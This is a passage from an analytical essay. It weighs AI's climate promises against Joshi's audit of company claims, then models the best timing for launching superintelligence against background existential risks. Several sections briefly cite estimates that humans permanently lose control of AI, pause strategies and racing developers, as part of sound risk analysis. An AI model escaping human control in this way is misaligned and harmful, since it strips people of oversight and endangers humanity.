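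The essay's remedy, public control of AI, is its weakest part. A government that controlled the computers could use more of them for climate research and refuse to run them on gas. But governments have failed to cut emissions, and controlling the computers would not change what their voters and industries want.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence Won’t Solve Climate Change* is much better at diagnosing the problem than at proposing a remedy. It argues that the technology already exists and that AI cannot fix most of what separates climate goals from results. Recent American history supports this diagnosis. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 subsidised clean energy on a very large scale, but the Trump administration has since scrapped large parts of it, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Up in 2029* describes. This happened because a different party came to power,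 not because solar panels and batteries got worse.

The most rigorous academic support comes from Barrett's theory of climate treaties, in which most countries free-ride even though they know exactly the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, six philosophers and computer scientists (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) call claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious and consider the reckless expansion of computing a bigger threat. Their scepticism also counts against the optimists, because if advanced AI is not close, neither is a climate rescue that depends on it. But theirs is an opinion essay, and it carries less weight than Barrett's model on what holds climate policy back.

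The critics overstate the separation between politics and technology. Existing technology can clean up most electricity and most cars, but steel, cement and long-distance flights are much harder. Cost is also a big reason climate policy is unpopular. A government that could offer voters a cheaper clean option would face less opposition, so an invention can sometimes weaken a political obstacle without changing anyone's mind about the climate.

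### How the AI boom adds to the obstacles

AI is also giving utilities and governments new reasons to keep fossil fuels. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building three gas-fired power plants to supply a single Meta data centre, according to *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026). Such plants can run for decades, and their owners will want to keep them running.

*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) lists several more cases. Duke Energy plans to keep some coal plants in the Carolinas open into the late 2030s, largely because of demand from data centres. Australia's Climate Change Authority recommended weaker targets for 2035, partly for the same reason. Ford has pulled back from electric cars and moved into battery storage for data centres, and some investors have left climate technology for AI.

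These examples make Huang's prediction look less reliable, though they do not show how much AI adds to emissions overall. Data centre operators can pay for new solar farms, but they can also pay for gas, and they compete for batteries and grid connections with people trying to electrify homes and transport.

### Joshi's audit of the promises

Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, wrote *The AI Climate Hoax* to find out what evidence lay behind the claim that AI would offset its own emissions. Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026) lists the six groups that commissioned and published Joshi's report: Stand.earth, Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. Most campaign on climate and technology and had an interest in a damning result. But Joshi put his full list of claims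 online, so anyone who distrusts how he classified them can redo the work.

He searched the internet for prominent documents arguing that AI would be good for the climate overall, and chose eight sources:

- two chapters of *Energy and AI*, a 2025 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy
- a 2025 research article by a team under the economist Nicholas Stern
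- a comment in *Nature* by a Microsoft executive
- Microsoft's 2023 sustainability playbook, its website and its 2025 sustainability report
- Google's 2025 environmental report

In September and October 2025 he extracted 154 claims that some use of AI would reduce emissions. He also counted claims that AI would make a climate technology cheaper or more efficient, even if they did not mention emissions. He set aside another 18 claims about adapting to a hotter world. For each claim he recorded the kind of AI involved and the strongest evidence cited.

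| Strongest evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic work | 26% |
| A company's website or report | 29% |
| News media, institutions, campaign groups or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the citations led to weak sources. The IEA's report included an estimate that AI tools could avoid up to half of the material wasted in construction, and Joshi traced it to the website of a cost-estimating company that offered no evidence. A claim that AI had cut a cruise line's fuel use by 5% came from a maritime website with no named authors.

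Two of Joshi's best examples came from Google. The company had often claimed that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030, and it used the figure in a policy document aimed at the European Union as late as April 2025. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Google also reported that its solar mapping tool would help partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. According to its footnotes, that total included all the emissions avoided by the rooftop panels concerned, even those from any panels that people would have installed without the tool.

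Joshi's other main finding is that 150 of the 154 claims were about what he calls traditional AI, such as wind forecasts or software that reads satellite images. The other four were about consumer generative AI, meaning the chatbots and image generators that the public uses, and all four came from Microsoft's 2023 playbook. One was that a programming assistant helps people write code up to 55% faster, which is not an emissions cut. Joshi found no case in which a tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable reduction in emissions. His sources were trying to promote AI and would presumably have cited such a case if they had one, so its absence is stronger evidence than it would be in a random sample.

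Most of the new demand for electricity comes from generative AI. Joshi cites projections by Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030. If wind forecasting helps the climate and chatbots do most of the damage, the benefits of wind forecasting don't justify the chatbots. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the research group Climate Change AI, also says that people can have the AI that helps the climate without the AI that uses so much energy.

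The figure of 150 depends partly on how Joshi categorized the claims. He counted generative systems built for a narrow purpose, such as one that proposes new chemical structures, as traditional AI. He did the same with 17 claims in which the kind of AI was unclear. His result therefore shows that hardly anyone credits consumer chatbots with cutting emissions, not that generative methods are useless for the climate. The two kinds of AI are also harder to separate than they used to be, since a general model such as GPT-6 Astra might help one customer design a battery and another write advertisements.

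### An unproven benefit

Stand.earth announced that 74% of the claims were "unproven", meaning that they cited no published academic work. A claim can be true without a citation, as when software cuts a ship's fuel use by 5% but nobody publishes a paper about it. A claim that does cite a paper may still rest on a simulation that fails in practice. Disproving one of these benefits would require comparing emissions with and without the tool and finding no difference.

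Joshi did not attempt this, and he accepts that his results do not rule out benefits from AI and that some of the examples involve real, measured reductions. He did not test the models that the IEA and Stern's team used to estimate worldwide savings, though he argues that weak examples cast doubt on models built from them. But he also calls the defence of AI as a net benefit "utterly implausible", and Jill McArdle of Beyond Fossil Fuels says there is "simply no evidence" for it. Both claims go further than the audit can support. The audit does establish that companies have not provided enough evidence to count AI's future savings against the emissions they cause today.

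### A future remedy as an excuse

Moral hazard is the tendency to take bigger risks when something else is expected to cover the loss. An insured driver, for example, may be less careful about where to park. Critics think AI's promised climate benefits similarly encourage people to take bigger risks with the climate, even though those benefits are not guaranteed.

Suppose some emissions will do damage worth 100, and a government would pay up to 100 to prevent them. If it believes there is a 60% chance that AI will later undo the damage at no cost, it will pay at most 40. If the true chance is 10%, it should pay up to 90, so it will wrongly reject every measure that costs between 40 and 90. Relying on a future remedy is reasonable if the odds are right, but the people who quote the odds often sell AI, and other people bear most of the damage if the remedy never arrives.

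Andreas Malm and Wim Carton make a broader version of the argument in their books *Overshoot* (2024) and *The Long Heat* (2025). According to a Grist review, they describe a new era of climate politics built on the idea that the world can pass its climate targets and use technology to lower the temperature later. AI is a particularly convenient remedy because its supporters do not have to say what it will invent.

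The public statements have grown bolder over the past three years. At the COP28 climate talks in 2023, Google's sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, was still offering AI as a way to meet climate goals, saying it could "supercharge climate solutions in this decisive decade". REDD-Monitor, in *AI climate hopium is going to burn the planet*, complained that she had not mentioned the huge rise in Google's own emissions.

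Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, went much further at an energy summit on 1 October 2024. A think tank that he funds held the summit, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that he listed ways to make data centres less wasteful, such as better batteries and power lines, but said AI's enormous needs would swamp all of them. He argued that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized" to meet them. Windows Central's *Former Google CEO says AI firms should build data centers* adds that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back and still have the problem.

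Schmidt's prediction has held up fairly well. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme published a report on how the world might exceed 1.5°C of warming and later return below it. In *On Overshoot and Democratizing AI* (2026), the sociologist Dana Fisher reads the report as an official admission that the Paris Agreement has failed. That is too strong, since the agreement also aims to keep warming well below 2°C, but its more ambitious 1.5°C goal is slipping out of reach.

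Schmidt's conclusion doesn't follow from his prediction. Joshi calls this kind of argument "tactical fatalism". Climate damage has no single threshold after which further emissions stop mattering, so missing 1.5°C is no reason to stop trying to avoid 2°C or 3°C. And if the world misses its goals because it is not organised to meet them, the obstacle is the one Gordon describes, and Schmidt gives no reason to think AI would do the organising.

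Huang has shifted similarly. For years he claimed that Nvidia's products would help solve climate change, and in 2024 he warned that "climate disasters are now normal". By late 2025 he was publicly praising the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, whom DeSmog's *Nvidia CEO Praises Trump Energy Chief* (2025) describes as a climate denier. In 2026 he told Klein to expect more fossil fuel first and sustainable energy later.

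### Company targets

The large technology companies set their own climate targets before or during the AI boom, so their conduct can be checked against their promises.

| Company | Target | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Halve emissions by 2030 | 2019 |
| Microsoft | Cut emissions by more than half by 2030 and remove more carbon than it emits | 2020 |
| Meta | Cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 42% by 2031 | 2021 |
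| Amazon | Reach net zero by 2040 | No base year |

Joshi found that most of these companies were moving away from their emissions targets. Most were doing so even after subtracting emissions to account for renewable energy certificates and contracts with wind and solar farms. Google's emissions were more than 50% higher in 2024 than in 2019. To halve its 2019 emissions by 2030, it would have to cut its current emissions by two-thirds in six years, or about 17% a year. Meta's target is easier to meet than it looks because it excludes suppliers' emissions, such as those from making the steel, concrete and chips for a new data centre.

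Google, Microsoft and Meta have all named AI as a cause of their growing use of energy or other resources. That does not prove moral hazard, because the companies are competing with one another and might have built just as many data centres if nobody had claimed that AI would help the climate. There is better evidence that the promise affects how they defend the expansion, as when Google presented its 5–10% figure to European policymakers. How far such promises have softened regulation is unknown.

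### An investor's reply

Andrew Beebe, an investor, answers the critics in Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He concedes that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $420 billion on data centres in 2025 and were on course to spend $745 billion in 2026. He also acknowledges the rise in Google's emissions and the company's work with a developer on a gas plant of nearly a gigawatt for a data centre in Texas. But he thinks people have focused on AI's demand for power for three years and neglected what AI can do.

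His first example is Google's 2024 trial on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. It concerned contrails, the heat-trapping trails of ice cloud behind aircraft. AI can help predict where they will form, so that pilots can fly around those areas.

A trial on real flights is far better evidence than a consultant's experience with clients, and it shows that AI has something to offer the climate. It does not refute Joshi's argument, because contrail prediction is the sort of narrow task that he already counts as traditional AI and needs only a tiny fraction of $745 billion worth of computers. It does not refute Gordon's argument either, because an airline that changes its routes bears any cost in fuel and planning while the whole world shares the benefit. Most airlines will probably wait until a government requires or pays them to do it.

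### When cheaper technology changes politics

Solar power is the best counterexample to the claim that the obstacles are political. Its price fell by more than 80% during the 2010s, and people who didn't care about the climate began buying it because it was cheap. Cheap panels also gave companies, workers and landowners a stake in clean energy. If AI made batteries or alternative proteins similarly cheap, it could get around opposition that climate campaigns have not overcome.

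This reply largely succeeds for things that people buy for their own benefit. As in the ten-bloc example, nobody needs a treaty once a cut pays for itself. Gordon himself helped make a compatible argument in *Climate Clarity* (Martinez-Diaz, Gordon and McBride, 2025), which says that a lasting American coalition for climate action has to connect the climate with health and affordability. Cheaper technology helps with affordability.

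Solar power also had a lot of political help. Governments, notably Germany's, subsidised it for years while it was expensive, and manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply by making many of them. The American repeal shows that an industry's supporters can lose a fight over subsidies even after its products have become cheap, though cheap panels keep selling without subsidies.

The reply fails for carbon removal. Jacobin's *Capitalists Want You to Stop Worrying About Climate Change* (2026) points out that removal cannot benefit from the market forces that spread solar panels and electric cars. The owner of a solar panel can use or sell its electricity, but the main benefit of a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air is a slightly cooler planet, which everyone gets whether or not they paid. AI might make the machine much cheaper, but governments would still have to pay for it or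 force polluters to. This is a serious weakness in any plan to emit now and clean up later, because the cleanup depends on the same political cooperation that was missing in the first place.

### What an audit of existing tools says about stronger ones

Supporters of AI can also rightly reply that Joshi examined claims made between 2023 and 2025, and that we can infer little from them about far more capable systems. Nobody could have predicted the achievements of modern medicine by auditing the remedies of 1850. Gordon accepts the general point and asks whether a dog could have imagined antibiotics.

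The reply shows that the audit doesn't prove AI will never do much for the climate, but it isn't evidence for the optimists' view either. If today's tools are a poor guide to future ones, nobody can reliably estimate the future benefit, while the gas plants in Louisiana will emit carbon dioxide either way. The systems most likely to transform energy research are also the ones that Yudkowsky and Hubinger fear most, so a full account of the bet would have to include risks beyond climate change.

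Confidence in stronger AI does not justify delaying emissions cuts. Even someone who expects a superintelligence to make carbon removal cheap by 2040 should want less carbon in the air by then, because that would leave less to remove and limit the damage if the prediction proved wrong.

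## Whether delay lowers or raises total risk

Waiting to build superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Bostrom's life-expectancy models do not identify the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving, but a much simpler calculation provides much of the answer.

### A model of surviving both dangers

Suppose that the background hazard is a constant *h* a year, and that launching a superintelligence in year *t* has a probability *p*(*t*) of causing an existential catastrophe. If the launch goes well, the superintelligence removes every remaining danger. Humanity has to survive both the wait and the launch, so its overall chance is

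e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

One more year of waiting costs *h* × (1 − *p*), because a catastrophe during the wait makes a difference only if the launch would have gone well. The extra year also lets safety researchers reduce the launch risk. If they cut it by a fraction *g* each year, the gain is *gp*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best moment to launch is when they are equal:

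*p* = *h*/(*g* + *h*)

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) credits this condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom. For example, launch risk today could be 10%, which matches Ord's estimate for AI, and safety progress could be 5% a year, which is only a guess.

| Background hazard | What it might represent | Launch when AI risk falls to | Best wait | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
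| 0.001% a year | Climate change alone, on Ord's estimate | 0.02% | 124 years | 99.9% |
| 0.036% a year | Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, on Ord's estimates | 0.7% | 53 years | 97.4% |
| 0.1% a year | Roughly everything on Ord's list except AI | 2% | 33 years | 94.9% |
| 0.3% a year | A far more dangerous world than Ord's | 5.7% | 11 years | 91.2% |
| 1% a year | A world in constant peril | Launch at once | None | 90% |

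The third row is higher than the second mainly because Ord also includes risks that are hard to name. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) lists Ord's estimates as 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 for other human-made risks.

Launching today gives a 90% chance of survival in every row. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, any wait of 20 to 50 years gives a survival chance within about half a percentage point of the best, and waiting a century is about as good as launching now. Launching immediately is best only if the background hazard is at least 0.56% a year, which is a 43% chance of a non-AI catastrophe every century.

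### How little climate change moves the date

If climate change were the only other danger, humanity should spend 124 years making AI safer before launching it. If all the non-AI dangers on Ord's list total 0.1% a year, removing climate change would postpone the best launch date by only about ten weeks. The best date would be less than two years earlier if climate change were ten times as dangerous as Ord estimates. Climate change alone would have to be more than 500 times as dangerous as he estimates to justify launching immediately.

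Kemp and colleagues argue that climate change could matter more through its effects on other dangers. McAleese worries that it could cause conflict over resources such as water, and that a desperate world might try risky technologies it would otherwise refuse. If climate change doubled all the other hazards, a very pessimistic assumption, the best wait would fall from 33 years to 19. But a more hostile world would probably also build AI less carefully, which would raise the launch risk and favor a longer wait.

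Existential risk from climate change therefore can't justify hurrying to build advanced AI. The case for hurrying has to depend on engineered pandemics, war and technologies that nobody has thought of yet. But Ord gives nuclear war the same 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe as climate change, so anyone who wants to hurry because of war must think it is much more dangerous than he does, or that it makes other catastrophes much more likely.

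### Why earlier estimates disagree

McAleese mostly favoured delay. Ord's 10% estimate already assumes that people will work hard on alignment, so McAleese put the risk of launching a superintelligence in 2022 at 50%. McAleese guessed that each extra year of research would reduce this risk by about one percentage point, while natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage together would add only about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds, and humanity could wait a thousand years without much danger.

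McAleese was less sure when the comparison included future technologies such as synthetic biology. Ord's figures for these technologies total about 8% over the century, close to his 10% for AI. But the case for delay depends on how much risk each extra year adds, which is about 0.08 percentage points if the 8% is spread evenly. That is far less than the one-point reduction McAleese expects from a year of safety research.

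The 8% risk would matter more if it came all at once. Suppose a dangerous biological technology will arrive in ten years and has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe unless a superintelligence already exists to prevent it. By then, on McAleese's guess, AI risk will have fallen to 40%. Launching a superintelligence just before the technology arrives gives humanity a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Launching afterwards is better only once AI risk has fallen below about 35%, which takes another five years. A known danger like this could justify hurrying to launch before the technology arrives, but after it arrives, waiting is better again.

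The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reached a more balanced result in an early model shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. It used a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The model spread the other 14 points evenly over 85 years, so getting advanced AI five years sooner would remove about 0.8 points of non-AI risk. The speed-up would increase total risk only if it raised the 5% risk from AI by more than about a sixth.

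Whether a five-year delay would lower total risk depends on how much safety research achieves in that time. Open Philanthropy gave the example of someone who thinks twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of research then lowers that risk by 0.125 percentage points on average, while a year of exposure to other dangers adds 0.164 points, so hurrying is slightly safer. Under the survival formula, which assigns a larger effect to early research, the same numbers favor waiting about three years, but the difference in total risk is small by either calculation.

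McAleese expects a year of research to achieve eight times as much as the person in that example does. Their estimates of the other dangers differ by only about a factor of two, even with future technologies included. So they disagree mostly about how quickly people can make AI safe, and nobody had data on that.

### The Great Filter

Some people suspect that all these estimates of the background hazard are too low. Katja Grace summarised Kenzi Amodei's argument for this in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars, but nobody has seen any sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. Something must therefore stop nearly every star from producing one. This obstacle is called the Great Filter.

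The filter might lie in the past, for example if life almost never begins, or ahead, in which case most civilisations at humanity's stage soon fail. Kenzi Amodei argues that hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate for a future filter, because a machine that destroyed its makers and then spread across the galaxy would be just as visible as they would have been. If the filter is ahead, it is more likely to be something that strikes before superintelligence arrives, perhaps a risk nobody has identified.

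Commenters in the reading group pointed out that an AI could destroy a civilisation and then not spread into space. One also argued that the known dangers don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the filter is behind us. That reply is sensible, but it doesn't apply to unknown dangers.

If the filter lies ahead, the argument also casts doubt on hurrying to build a friendly superintelligence as a way to survive it. Other civilisations could presumably have done the same, and if it had worked, many of them would probably have spread far enough to be visible, yet we see none.

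The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is still a reason to allow for a higher hazard. If there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1% a year instead of 0.1%, the best wait in the earlier example falls from 33 years to about 22. That is a big change, but far too small to justify an immediate launch.

### Why standing still is dangerous

Much earlier work compared risky progress with perfectly safe stagnation. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that this comparison is wrong once any dangerous technology exists, because a catastrophe will happen eventually if the yearly risk never falls, however small it is. They instead consider how the risk changes as technology advances.

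In the previous version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again. If this kept happening, they would eventually fail to survive it.

But "eventually" can be a very long time. Humanity has an even chance of lasting about 700 years if the annual risk is 0.1%, and about 23,000 years if it is McAleese's 0.003%. The argument is a good objection to stopping technology forever, but not to a ten-year pause.

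A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, doubted even the long-run claim. The commenter expected the hazard to drop nearly to zero if growth stopped for a thousand years, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. Ord's estimates give this some support. He attributes most non-AI risk to engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies, and much of that danger presumably depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

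In the simplest case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, so total risk is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed across levels. Moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the total risk from that stage, even though yearly risk may rise sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the same tradeoff in an earlier model by Aschenbrenner, in which faster growth makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous years.

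The gain from faster progress can be quite small. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival, and the current hazard is 0.1% a year. Jumping ten years ahead in all technologies raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also added slightly more than one percentage point to the risk of launching a superintelligence, the gain would disappear.

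### Getting rich enough to buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner borrow from environmental economics to explain why the hazard might eventually fall. Pollution often rises as a poor country industrialises and then falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about another factory. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and existential risk might follow one too.

In the model, people can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. When they are poor, they value each dollar too much to give any up, so new technology raises the hazard. As they get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. Eventually they start spending heavily on safety, and the hazard falls. In the worked example, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now. People who expect faster growth also have a better future to protect, so they spend more on safety even before the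 growth arrives.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, humanity's long-run survival depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by more than half, safety spending can grow quickly enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain in the long run. They use a reduction of about 65%, in line with mainstream economic estimates.

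This is a good argument for economic growth but a poor one for taking a large risk to get superintelligence. If people spend more on safety as they grow richer, the background hazard will fall without superintelligence, and humanity will have less need to take that risk.

The model also assumes that governments balance safety against consumption sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley (2024), who argue that the current response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for a government that gives the distant future little weight. Governments that underspend on safety may keep doing so long after they can afford to spend more.

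The result concerns technology in general, so it doesn't follow that speeding up every individual technology is safe. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up the dangerous technology makes catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have survived. AI could be like this if alignment research takes a fixed number of years however fast the systems improve. Delaying superintelligence would also be very different from stagnation if vaccines, clean energy and ordinary AI continued to advance.

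### When faster experiments raise the risk

Hurrying can lower or raise transition risk, depending on how much it increases the danger per year. If developers double their speed, they reach a given level of technology in half the time. If the yearly danger also doubles, the total risk stays the same. If the yearly danger rises by less than that, the total risk falls, and if it quadruples, the total risk doubles.

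The yearly danger might well rise faster than the speed of development if people need to learn from one experiment before starting the next. This seems plausible for AI, because a company that trains a stronger model every few months has less time to find out what was wrong with the last one.

Suppose that passing through a stage at normal speed carries a 1% risk from existing dangers and a 4% risk from experiments, and that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk from experiments. Going slower is then safer, up to a point.

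| Speed | Risk from existing dangers | Risk from experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
| Normal | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Half | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Quarter | 4% | 1% | 5% |

Half speed is best here, and stopping altogether is a mistake because the existing dangers never go away. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same general conclusion, that the safest speed may have a limit but is always above zero if the existing world poses any danger. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, quotes the passage from the 2025 version of their paper.

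Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster development has an ambiguous effect on risk when development itself is dangerous, and that their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. 2PM misreads their work as showing that slowing down makes the world safer only under "extremely narrow conditions", but an ideal speed above zero can still be much slower than the current one.

### Testing the assumptions

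The survival model assumes that an aligned superintelligence ends all other danger, but it might end only some of it. Open Philanthropy thought biological weapons could become much less dangerous while nuclear weapons remained a serious threat. If superintelligence removes only half of the background hazard, a year's delay adds half as much avoidable risk. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best delay then rises from 33 years to about 46.

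The model also assumes that people use the extra time well. With a launch risk of 10% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, safety work has to cut the launch risk by at least 0.9% a year for any delay to be worthwhile. That is a modest target, but Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger.

Gan examines the last stretch of development, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at practically everything. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses for the numbers, this stretch takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that humans permanently lose control of AI. Surveys of AI researchers put the risk of such a catastrophe much lower, with medians of 5–10%. The worked example also suggests that strict regulation could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect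 of a one-year pause, which implies that each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

If that is right, delay is extremely valuable. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computers that normally improve AI switched to safety work, would cut the risk from 75% to 15%. If the company instead used all its computers to serve customers during the pause, safety research would advance less than a quarter as fast.

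Gan also finds that a pause can come too late. By about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the existing system is already dangerous to run and little further development remains for the research to make safer. Bostrom, by contrast, prefers to pause after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. If stronger AI triples the productivity of safety research and half of the early lessons become useless along the way, the best time to pause in Gan's model is around month nine, which is somewhat closer to Bostrom's view. The best length and timing of a pause both depend on whether lessons from weak systems still apply to strong ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

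The background hazard is unlikely to stay constant either. If cheap biotechnology makes it grow by 5% a year from 0.1%, the best wait falls from 33 years to about 17. If better vaccines and screening make it shrink by 5% a year, launching is never better than waiting a little longer. Protective technology therefore reduces the danger directly and also allows more time to make AI safe. McAleese similarly recommends differential development, so that a delay to AI doesn't leave humanity unprepared for other risks.

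The least realistic assumption is that somebody chooses the launch date for all of humanity. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading developers stopped, a rival would need about a year to catch up. In the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader that pauses alone also has about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, though this largely reflects the catch-up time the model assumes. No company or country can wait 33 years by itself. In the basic example, a one-year delay improves humanity's chances by only about 0.4 percentage points.

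Delay can increase risk if it lets a less careful rival launch first. Suppose the leading company could cut the risk from its own launch from 10% to 9% by waiting two years, but a rival whose system carries a 15% risk might launch in the meantime. If the chance of that is more than one in six, launching now is safer. Companies use this reasoning to justify staying in the race, and it can be correct for each of them while making everyone less safe.

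In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts more into speed, and the system that wins the race is more dangerous. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that winning would leave it worse off.

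Governments may also weigh the dangers differently from humanity as a whole. By the survival formula, a government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would accept a launch risk of nearly 17%, while humanity, facing a yearly hazard of 0.1%, should wait until the launch risk falls to 2%. The government that most fears its own destruction therefore has the strongest reason to launch first, even if the war it fears would not cause human extinction.

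### Harm short of extinction

The survival model excludes catastrophes that humanity survives, including nearly all the damage that climate change is likely to do. Delaying advanced AI would mean failing to prevent some of that harm, which should be counted separately.

One way to weigh the benefits of delay against its harms is to count only people alive today. In the basic example, the first year of delay lowers the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, that saves 33 million lives on average. The delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented only if a superintelligence could have prevented more than 33 million deaths that year.

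The benefit to the climate is far too small to outweigh the case for waiting. If climate change killed a million people a year and a superintelligence could stop all those deaths immediately, the best wait would fall from 33 years to about 30. Even this greatly overstates the benefit, because the carbon already in the air would go on warming the planet. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so curing ageing and most diseases could outweigh the case for waiting, as it does in Bostrom's life-expectancy models. Counting future generations would shift the result back towards waiting.

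Delay also deprives people of the ordinary benefits of better AI. Gan estimates this loss separately and does not weigh it against the risk of catastrophe. One policy spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path with all spare computing power devoted to safety. Customers get nothing for two and a half years, and the value of AI services over five years falls by 13%. If safety research works as well as Gan's main scenario assumes, a milder policy that starts with seven and a half months of safety work reduces that value by only about 4% and keeps the danger within the same monthly limit.

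How much delay harms the climate depends on which technology is delayed. Each year without cheaper clean energy adds carbon that will warm the planet for centuries, whereas a delayed vaccine mainly harms the people who fall ill in the meantime. But governments could avoid much of that carbon with existing solar panels, batteries and forecasting tools, even if superintelligence is delayed.

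## Whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes

Researchers often sort AI's effects on the climate into three levels, following a 2022 article by Kaack and colleagues. Computing-related emissions come from making and running the hardware. Application-level effects are the immediate results of using AI for a task, such as a shorter delivery route. Systemic effects appear when people change their behaviour in response, for example by ordering more deliveries because they are cheaper.

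*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% were positive about AI. But 58% of the studies examined applications and only 11% examined systemic effects. Application studies were positive 92% of the time, compared with 53% for systemic ones. None of the studies explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens high-emission industries. Much of the favourable result therefore comes from what researchers chose to study, since those who test energy-saving tools usually report savings.

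### Stern's estimate of the savings

In *Green and intelligent* (June 2025), Stern, Romani and colleagues estimated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035, while data centres would add 0.4–1.6 GtCO2e. One GtCO2e is the amount of greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Sales of new products usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills up. Stern and colleagues drew these curves from the history of similar technologies. They then rated each low-carbon product on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is, using a five-colour scale from dark red (−2) to dark green (+2). Each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings corresponds to a market share. AI's effect is the difference between the product's share in 2035 with the ratings they expect anyway and its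 share with the ratings they expect if AI improves it.

Because the curve is steep in the middle, changing one colour can add many percentage points to a product's market share. The colours for 2035 are judgements, and experts' opinions also helped set how much each rating counts. Outsiders can't easily check the calculation, because the data belong to Systemiq, a consultancy where most of the authors work, and are available only on request.

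Stern and colleagues applied the method to three sectors that produce nearly half of the world's emissions. They estimated efficiency gains separately and added them.

| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | Possible yearly cut by 2035 (GtCO2e) | Main way AI would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | 1.8 | More usable output from solar and wind farms |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | 0.9–3.0 | Better and cheaper alternative proteins |
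| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | 0.5–0.6 | More shared journeys, cheaper electric cars |

Nearly all of the gap between the estimated savings of 3.2 and 5.4 GtCO2e comes from food. Stern and colleagues expect alternative proteins, which replace meat and dairy products, to have 8–14% of the market in 2035 without AI. AI raises this to 18–33% in their ambitious case and 27–50% in their highly ambitious case. Each extra percentage point of market share saves about 0.085 GtCO2e. Alternative proteins account for 3.0 of the 5.4 GtCO2e.

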